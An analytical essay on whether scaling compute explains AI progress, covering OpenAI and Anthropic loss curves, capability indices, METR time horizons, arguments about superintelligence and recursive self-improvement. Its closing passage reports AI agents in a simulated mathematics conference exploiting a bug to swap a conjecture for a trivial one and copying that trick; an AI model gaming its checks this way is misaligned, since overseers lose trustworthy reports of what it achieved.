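Comparing later models requires a measure that works across generations. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, which means that the best models all score close to the maximum. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore links many benchmarks on a single scale. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s, and finds the values that best fit this formula:

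Expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score 88%, and one 10 points below it should score 12%. Models scored on both an old benchmark and a new one put the two on the same scale, so the index can compare models that have no useful benchmark in common.

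Anthropic uses its own version of the index, called AECI. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the leader of the 2020 scaling-law study, responded to Pachocki's disclosure with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In it he published the loss of Anthropic's models since Claude 1 and compared OpenAI's losses with AECI scores. The table combines Pachocki's figures with those in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

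| OpenAI model | Base model's loss | AECI | Ability Pachocki associates with this loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | – | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | – | productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | – |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 | new results on open mathematical problems |
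| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – | – |

The loss hardly moved from GPT-4 to o3, and as Mowshowitz noted, it had barely changed by GPT-5.2 either. Over that period the models went from chatting and writing short programs to solving hard mathematics problems and carrying out long coding tasks.

The series may not track general ability, because OpenAI measured loss on its own code, and a company can lower a model's loss on code by training it on more code without improving it much at anything else. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most today. He left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training text makes their loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits it used little test data.

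The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have hidden some progress. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, which usually means fewer tokens for the same text, each harder to predict because it contains more. If the new tokenizer cut OpenAI's code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 per new token would equal 0.86 per old token, and GPT-4o would be clearly better than GPT-4 at prediction. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests reporting loss per byte of text, which allows comparisons between models with different tokenizers.

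Kaplan's disclosure makes it harder to maintain Ord's suspicion that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Anthropic measured loss on different data and in different units from OpenAI, so the two companies' numbers can't be compared directly (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). But Claude's loss also fell slowly at first and faster later. It fell by about 0.018 a year from March 2023 to February 2025 (from 0.313 to 0.279), and by about 0.043 a year from April to November 2026 (from 0.250 to 0.225, including unreleased models). This acceleration is milder than OpenAI's, so part of the bend in OpenAI's curve could still come from its choice of test data.

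Kaplan also argues that small choices can change loss without changing the finished product. For example, how developers lower the learning rate at the end of pretraining affects the base model's loss but may make no difference after reinforcement learning. A difference in loss of one or two thousandths between models therefore means little.

### GPT-4.5, the test of size

GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the closest thing to a public test of what size alone could still achieve. By then many people doubted that more pretraining would bring large gains. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI made GPT-4.5 larger than any of its earlier models and did not train it to reason at length before answering. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher,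 wrote at the time that it used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4.

The larger model predicted text better than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower, and scored ten points higher on AECI. Many people found it disappointing, largely because o1 had come out two months earlier. Although its base model was no better than GPT-4o's, o1 scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 soon scored 22 points higher.

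GPT-4.5 did well compared with other models that don't reason at length. Epoch AI finds that the best such models gained about 6 ECI points a year. GPT-4.5 came out nine months after GPT-4o and scored ten points higher, a gain that would take more than a year and a half at that rate. Scaling up therefore still worked, but it had become an expensive way to get a gain that OpenAI could exceed by training a smaller model to reason.

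OpenAI may have changed the data and the method as well as the size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. If those changes helped, size contributed less than ten points, though it could have contributed more if the run had problems that a second attempt would have fixed.

### Reasoning models and GPT-5

The base model's loss does not predict how much a reasoning model improves on its predecessor. 机器之心 also reports this pattern at Anthropic. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their AECI scores were 130, 132.9 and 140.5. The larger gain came with 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three that could reason at length.

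Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. A developer who knows the loss can predict how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining, but not how much reinforcement learning will then add. This limits Pachocki's claim that loss largely describes the whole range of abilities from GPT-2 to the present. He concedes an exception for chain-of-thought reasoning, but that exception is large. From GPT-4o to o3, a change of 0.002 in loss accompanied a gain of 22 points, more than twice what GPT-4.5 gained from a fall of 0.028.

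GPT-5 (August 2025) is stronger evidence against size as the explanation, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less total compute to train it than to train GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not confirmed this, but the scores of the smaller versions are consistent with it. On ECI, Epoch AI gives 142.0 to GPT-5 mini and 138.8 to GPT-5 nano, the smallest version. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the index. The two indices differ by a point or two for some models, so GPT-5 nano may be no better than GPT-4.5, but its price was a tiny fraction of GPT-4.5's.

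The wider field improved in the same way that year. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, October 2025) reported that reasoning models had brought large gains "largely without the need for larger training runs". Over about ten months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25%. On FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, the best score rose from about 10% to about 25%.

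These steps are evidence against the claim that scale caused the gains if "scale" means a larger model or a larger training run. They are consistent with the claim if scale includes inference compute, since a reasoning model loses most of its advantage when it has to answer briefly. Earlier scaling also mattered, because OpenAI's reasoning models built on GPT-4's capabilities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes how the stages depend on one another. Pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it use that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge to tasks.

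### OpenAI's models of 2026

Pretraining improved quickly again in 2026. Mowshowitz traces the start of this to GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the research organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They did not use the unreleased model in the fit.

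OpenAI has not published the compute behind any of these models, so it is unclear whether more compute caused this fall. Raschka says he would love to see the same curve plotted against training FLOP. A rough estimate is possible from GPT-4.5, whose loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss is a further 0.115 lower, about 4.1 times that drop. If GPT-4.5's improvement came from using 5 to 10 times as much compute as GPT-4o, the further drop would take roughly 700 to 13,000 times GPT-4.5's compute at the same rate.

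Compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year, or about 17-fold over the 21 months between the two models. The estimate favors the scaling explanation, because under a power law each successive increase in compute yields a smaller gain. Unless GPT-4.5's training run went unusually badly, OpenAI must have improved its methods or its data a great deal, so scaling alone almost certainly does not explain this step.

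Pachocki's account fits this, since he credits long-term research along with compute investments. He attributes a smaller part of the acceleration to automation, but says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. More compute may still have been necessary to train the models and to run the experiments behind the new methods.

Pachocki emphasises research mathematics most. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and he says that groundbreaking results began once it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. He reports similarly new abilities in cybersecurity at losses below 0.8. The change in mathematics from a year of failures to a run of successes was qualitative, and it coincided with a much better base model.

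It also probably coincided with better post-training and better software for managing long attempts, so it doesn't show that lower loss was the cause. OpenAI could test this by giving several base models with different losses the same post-training and then the same problems. A comparison between companies might also help. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's dataset, with the same tokenizer, and got 0.819, which Suleyman placed near the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. If Pachocki is right about loss, models built on these two should be about equally capable after similar post-training.

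机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss fell roughly 4 to 10 times faster from early 2026, with no comparable acceleration in ECI, a broader measure of capability. Capability had risen quickly while loss was almost flat, and it kept rising at roughly the same pace when loss began to fall steeply. Better pretraining may have taken over as the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out, or the new abilities may lie in areas that few benchmarks test, such as open research problems. In either case, a forecaster could not have used a fixed rate to convert a fall in loss into a gain in capability.

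Pachocki expects the relation to change again as models approach the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, a value nobody knows. He thinks the curve will flatten while each small improvement in loss brings a larger gain in intelligence. That may be right, but it makes his proposal harder to test, because rapid progress in capability would be compatible with either a steep curve or a flat one.

### Claude models below 10²⁶ FLOP

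Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, has disclosed an upper limit on the training compute of many of its models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that many took considerably less. These included models that advanced the frontier at release. The limit is only five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and a fifth of its estimate for Grok 4.

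backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a note on the forum LessWrong, that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning. The word "most" in Anthropic's statement allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to the note that the statement would still be true if the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more. He thinks they did, and suggests that Fable 5 may have used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He had earlier guessed the same figure for the Opus 4 models, but has since lowered that estimate. Anthropic has not said which models were above the limit, so its strongest released models may well be among them.

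Even so, a Claude model under the limit was probably trained with less than half of GPT-4.5's compute and was far more capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* quotes McCandlish as crediting much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He also believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If so, they may have needed larger runs for similar results. Both claims make Anthropic look good, and outsiders can't check them.

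Anthropic's own figures show gains of several kinds in 2026:

| Claude model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 (June 2026) | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Unreleased, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

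From 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, the base model improved and the score rose substantially. Fable 5.1 then gained 4.7 points with almost no change in loss, so that gain must have come mainly from later stages of training. The unreleased August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but a slightly lower score. The November model had a lower loss and a higher score than Fable 5.2, and Kaplan says it is the most capable model Anthropic uses internally.

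Kaplan goes further than McCandlish. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. This would end the link between bigger runs and better models that held from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

Compute would still be important. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI development, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Total spending on compute has kept growing fast, by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 at OpenAI, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

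A final training run under 10²⁶ FLOP is a very small part of Anthropic's budget of nearly $40 billion a year. By Epoch AI's estimate of chip performance per dollar, and assuming the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, $1 billion worth of chips could do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 33 days. If the chips last four years, those 33 days account for about $23 million of their price, excluding the cost of electricity and buildings. Most of the budget therefore goes to serving customers and to other work on building models.

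Scale may have caused the Claude steps of 2026 in a different way than the scaling explanation describes. With more chips, researchers can test more ideas, and the ideas that work allow a modest training run to produce a much better model. One can't predict this improvement by extending a scaling law, because scaling laws describe what happens when the method stays the same.

### Whether progress has sped up

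Benchmarks fairly consistently show faster progress since 2024. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index rose 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In its later figures, the best score has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR times people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve like this:

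P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success declines on longer tasks. If b = 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon at 50% success has a 4-hour horizon at 80%, because 1 / (1 + 4/16) = 0.8. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models METR has measured, has roughly these horizons.

Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) gives a 50% horizon of 41 minutes for o1 and 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which came out about a year later, so the horizon doubled twice in that time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what METR could measure with its existing tasks. Epoch AI estimates that horizon growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

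The two measures support each other less than they seem to, because both depend heavily on coding and other tasks with answers that a program can check. Reinforcement learning works best on these tasks, so when companies began to use it on a large scale, both measures would have risen faster even if AI had improved no faster at anything else. The timing still rules out better pretraining as the reason for the acceleration, because capability accelerated in 2024, when OpenAI's pretraining loss had almost stopped falling.

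Whether progress sped up again in 2026 is less certain. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's researchers studied Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. They thought that AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. The released models alone could also fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change of pace. Evidence from the unreleased models makes a lasting acceleration more likely.

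Other explanations are possible. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam attributes much of Anthropic's public acceleration to catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but said it is hard to know by how much. Anthropic redacted METR's most detailed evidence, so outsiders cannot check how much each factor contributed.

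### How benchmark horizons compare with real work

Naam argues that both measures greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He cites data that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own staff gave to AI models. The models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for faulty tools and ambiguous or impossible requests.

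For the benchmark side of the comparison, he uses a rule of thumb that every five-point gain in ECI doubles the 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every four months. Horizons estimated this way were about 9 hours for OpenAI, 33 times its internal figure, and about 6 hours for Google, 41 times its internal figure.

Some of the gap arises because METR measures how long a task takes a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who already knows the project may be up to ten times as fast. If staff at OpenAI and Google judge task length by their own speed, this could explain a factor of ten and leave a factor of about three or four unexplained. Benchmark tasks also need clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, while much real work has neither. Bengio and colleagues add that developers sometimes tune models for benchmarks in ways that don't carry over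 to real applications.

Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied, so the gap widened. A constant gap would matter little for the trend, because a factor of 33 is a delay of about 20 months if horizons double every four months. The data cover only five months at one company, and staff may give a better model harder or vaguer tasks, which would hide some of its improvement. If the pattern continues, the steps of 2026 will have been smaller in ordinary use than on the benchmarks.

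This affects the size of the steps more than their causes. There is no sign that judging the models on real work would reverse their order, for example by putting GPT-4.5 ahead of o3. For each step, the table lists the compute, the other changes and the interpretation that the step best supports.

| Step | Training compute | What else changed | What became possible | Reading supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
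| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | about 70× | little | learning a task from examples in the prompt | sufficiency; predictive for loss but not for abilities |
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | about 63× | far more text per parameter; training to follow instructions | fluent conversation, then useful written reasoning | predictive for loss; causal very likely; sufficiency doubtful |
| GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 | perhaps 5–10× | not disclosed | moderate gains on many tasks | sufficiency, for a moderate gain |
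| GPT-4o to o3 | base model's loss almost unchanged | reinforcement learning and longer reasoning | much harder mathematics and coding | causal for inference compute, not for model size |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 | lower, by Epoch AI's estimate | more reliance on training to reason | better results at a much lower price | none, for training compute |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra | not disclosed | new pretraining methods, some with AI contributions | results on open mathematical problems | causal possible; sufficiency very unlikely |
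| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to the Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ FLOP for most | better algorithms and more reinforcement learning | software tasks that take a person many hours | causal for research compute, perhaps; sufficiency very unlikely |

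## Whether scale could carry AI beyond human level

No AI system has yet passed human level at nearly everything, so there is no history of this step to examine. The case that scale could produce such a system rests on an argument about how AI methods extend, a comparison with brains, and estimates of how long compute, data and spending can keep growing.

### From AI to AI+ to AI++

In 2010 Chalmers laid out the argument for superintelligence as a series of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise fails. He defines AI as a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++ is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

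1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Soon after" means within decades. Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to continue could stop them.

For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people could in principle copy in software. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers who can plan should manage it much faster. Scale has no special role in either argument. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms, so he considered hardware trends a poor guide to when AI would arrive.

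Scale could matter to the second premise. Chalmers argues that developers will probably create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by reproducing better. Copying a brain in software isn't extendible either, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the learning process.

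Chalmers argued that a small, finite extension of a method is enough to get from AI to AI+. He was answering the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers doubts that any single method would lead to AI++, and expects more intelligent systems to keep inventing new methods. In his argument, adding scale would at most have to take AI from the level of an average person to just past the level of the best one.

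### How far adding scale extends

Pretraining has been an extendible method over at least part of its range, as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 showed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the rate of return from Epoch AI's data on many models:

Gain in ECI points ≈ 6.5 × ln(increase in training compute)

By the formula, a fivefold increase in compute adds about 10 points on the index, and a tenfold increase about 15. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o on Anthropic's version of the index with perhaps 5 to 10 times the compute, which is about what the formula predicts or slightly worse. A gain of 40 points would take about 470 times the compute, or less than four years of growth at the recent rate of fivefold a year. The return on compute alone may be lower, because the models with more compute often had better methods too. No one knows how many points separate an average person from the most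 able one, so we can't tell from the formula whether 40 would be enough.

Genewein and colleagues think that in theory more compute would be enough to reach superintelligence and go beyond it. Their model of perfect intelligence, AIXI, considers every hypothesis that a computer could represent and plans using all of them. No computer can run AIXI, but some programs approximate it more closely as they are given more compute. The simple versions need too much compute to be practical.

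Real AI models avoid most of that search through assumptions built into their design or learned from their data. These assumptions save a great deal of compute at first but can later limit what the model can do. For example, a model that can attend to only a fixed length of text can't use anything beyond that length, however fast its chips are. Genewein and colleagues expect returns to diminish until someone changes the design. They also find that today's models plateau fairly quickly when given more compute to produce each answer.

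Another worry is that models trained mainly on human writing might be limited to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity.

No person of that time could have done so either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics and experiments, so the example may only show that discovery needs new evidence. The results on open mathematical problems in 2026 show that models can go beyond their training text where a program or an expert can check a proof. These results are weaker evidence for fields such as biology, where testing a new idea may require a slow experiment.

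### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers's third premise depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than its designer, intelligence increases about a hundredfold after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

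A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks pointed out that the same reasoning would predict a "teaching explosion", in which a teacher better than any existing one trains even better teachers, and so on. Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the limits of the brain may cause diminishing returns. AI design may be different, but the form of the argument can't show that it is.

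The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could become many times more intelligent than people within a few years. Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives four reasons.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Moore's law continued only because the industry kept hiring more researchers as productivity per researcher fell 18-fold. Genewein and colleagues reply that human researchers take years to train, whereas a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within weeks by adding chips or taking them from other work. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as they estimate, the same budget would cover the increase after about 15 months. But AI researchers would also need to run experiments, which this reply does not account for.

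If AI improves only one part of training, the other parts can limit the overall gain. Suppose training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. Training would then need 50.5% of the original compute, making it less than twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues use a model of this kind to explain why AI research might speed up for a while and then stall. Progress could resume if AI learned to improve the other process too.

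Chalmers accepts that resources and physics impose limits, but he sees little reason to think human intelligence is close to the maximum, since evolution would have had to arrive there by coincidence. His answer addresses where progress must finally stop, but Thorstad's objection also concerns cost, which could slow progress long before then.

**Hardware growth brings diminishing gains in intelligence.** The number of transistors on leading chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but computers did not become that much more intelligent. Thorstad cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

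Whether a gain is linear depends on the scale, however. In chess, a lead of 400 Elo points means an expected score of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in that ratio. Chalmers concedes that his own argument can likewise succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on a logarithmic version of it.

Cunningham and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much improvements in algorithms raise capability and how much capability raises research effort, then multiplying the two. If measuring capability on a different scale doubles the first number, it halves the second, so the product stays the same.

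Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers points out that a fairly small advantage in ability over an average person let Alan Turing design a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. According to Harris, Thorstad objects that this supports the thesis at one point in history, but the argument needs it to hold throughout history. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent than he was but did not design the first computer.

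Chalmers partly answers both points in his paper. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. It can also be about programming ability instead of intelligence, provided that better programmers build still better programmers and that other important abilities improve along with programming. These changes make the thesis easier to believe, but one example from the history of computing is very little evidence that it would hold for 49 generations.

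### Whether a bigger brain made the difference

The human brain may be an example of scale producing a new level of intelligence. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reported that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly as many as expected for a primate brain of its size. That is about three times as many as a chimpanzee or gorilla has. A rodent brain with as many neurons would weigh around 35 kilograms, because rodent neurons get bigger as the brain does.

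If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with three times as many parts, the increase in size might account for language, mathematics and science. That would support the sufficiency reading for at least one large step in intelligence.

Comparisons with other animals make this less convincing. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, but only about 2% are in the cerebral cortex, the part of the brain most involved in thought. The number in the cortex predicts intelligence better, and people have about 16 billion there to the elephant's 5.6 billion. But by one estimate the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion, more than twice the human figure. Brain volume is also a poor guide to intelligence among people. A meta-analysis by Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) found a correlation of 0.24 with test scores, so volume accounts for only about 6% of the variation.

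Much of the difference between people and other apes may come from learning from one another. Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged two and a half. The two groups did about equally well on problems involving space, quantity and cause, but the children did far better on social tasks, especially copying a solution that someone had shown them. The children's brains were already much larger than a chimpanzee's, but they had not had any schooling.

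People also had brains of about the modern size for some 300,000 years before they developed writing or science, so larger brains may have been necessary for these advances but were not sufficient. Genewein and colleagues therefore distinguish changes to the brain from the growth of shared knowledge and from the division of labour. Einstein, for example, needed the physics and mathematics of earlier generations and other people to grow his food.

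Chalmers thinks culture is no obstacle to AI, because designers can place AI systems among other intelligent systems or give them a simulated culture. Language models have much of human culture in their training data, so they have already had much of the benefit that people got from culture. The comparison with brains is therefore a weak guide to what more parameters would add. Further gains might come from AI systems creating knowledge that later systems learn from, which would improve the models even if they stayed the same size.

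### DeepMind's four pathways

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from AGI to ASI, which could all operate at once:

| Pathway | How it would work | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | more compute, larger models and more data | which abilities an increase in scale would bring |
| New paradigms | very different designs or training methods | nobody can predict what they would be |
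| Groups of agents | many AGIs working in organisations or markets | how large groups of AI systems behave |
| Recursive improvement | AI systems help to build better AI systems | whether progress would accelerate or soon die out |

On one view, it would be hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today, amount to artificial superintelligence. Scaling could then produce superintelligence even if no single system became more intelligent than a person.

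The amount of work would certainly match that of the tens of thousands of specialists in their definition of ASI. In ten years, 20,000 specialists do 200,000 years of work. A million AI systems running at ten times human speed would do ten million years of work in one year.

But by their definition an AGI only matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, while the specialists are experts. A million people of median ability could not solve a problem that needs a great mathematician just by dividing it up. The claim is more plausible if the AI systems can become experts. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks, and point out that copies can pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their parameters. They leave open which problems large groups could solve and how to coordinate the groups.

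They are more sceptical that adding compute can make a single system more intelligent. They say that scaling up pretraining alone will not reach AGI, let alone ASI, and that in practice continued progress needs new ideas, probably along with more compute. Their view is close to the causal reading of the scaling explanation, but it rejects the sufficiency reading for individual models.

### Whether AI needs new methods

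The best-known defence of scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods able to use more computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a task. He gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples, and attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation, a generalised form of Moore's law.

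"The Bitter Lesson", an essay by Richard Sutton, recommends methods that keep improving with more compute, chiefly search and learning. It doesn't claim that any particular method will keep improving, and Sutton doubts that language models will. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions.

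Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes closer to saying that scale is enough. His "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis holds that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, including compute, plenty of good data, long training and a training goal that scales. The last ingredient lets the hypothesis accommodate many changes in how models are trained. When the industry added reinforcement learning to next-token prediction, it added a new training goal, which a critic could just as easily call a new method.

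Three prominent critics think AI needs something that larger language models won't provide:

- Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wants systems that learn how the world works from video and other sensory data, and that predict the important features of what happens next instead of every detail. He estimates that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as the text used to train a large language model.
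- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules, as in ordinary computer programs.
- François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. He favours combining neural networks with a search for short programs that solve a new problem.

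Both sides can find support in the progress since 2022. Deep learning kept improving when Marcus's title had suggested it would stall. But the gains came increasingly from reinforcement learning, long reasoning and tools that let models write and run programs. Marcus wrote in 2025 that such tools vindicated his view, since running a program is a way of using explicit rules. The jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores when reasoning models arrived fits Chollet's claim that size alone would not be enough. It fits Sutton's lesson equally well, because the new method was general and used more compute.

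Much of the disagreement is about how large a change counts as a new method. Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the current approach, such as better memory or the ability to keep learning after training, from paradigm shifts, such as a completely new architecture. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current approach needs some evolution to reach AGI, and think a paradigm shift would probably come only if those improvements ran out. If they are right, scale alone is not enough to reach AGI, but LeCun's stronger claim that AI needs a different foundation could still be wrong.

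### AI that does its own research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design even better machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that this might not happen, even if AI did all the research. An explosion also requires each improvement to lead to enough further improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

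They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. In their model, this requires:

r × e × s > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, e is the gain in research effort from each additional ECI point, and s is the number of ECI points gained from a given improvement in algorithms. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They set s to 6.5, assuming that better algorithms help as much as the equivalent amount of compute. The threshold for e is therefore 1 / 6.5, or about 15%.

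Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. By this estimate, Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive. To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points less. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold speedup. Spread over 16 points, this is a gain of about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

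The product r × e × s is then about 0.56, too low for self-sustaining acceleration. If the values stayed constant, the feedback would still eventually make algorithms improve about 2.3 times as fast as they would without it (1 / (1 − 0.56)).

The estimate is very rough. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold speedup is probably exaggerated, and human labour is only part of what goes into research, so the true gain per point could be well below 9%. But if algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI guessed in February 2026, and research effort only triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a 9% gain would pass. Research effort may also be more than tripling, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

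The feedback also seems to be getting stronger. In a comparison of decisions made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview outperformed human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025. AI systems do well on optimisation problems that take people 8 to 40 hours, but they still fail most complex debugging problems.

AI might therefore accelerate at some tasks and not at others. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term. They expect fast progress in software and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and slower progress elsewhere. Automatic checks can also go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where AI agents tried to prove difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and others copied the trick, although some agents protested.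 If AI research rewarded results like these, scores would improve without the systems becoming more capable.

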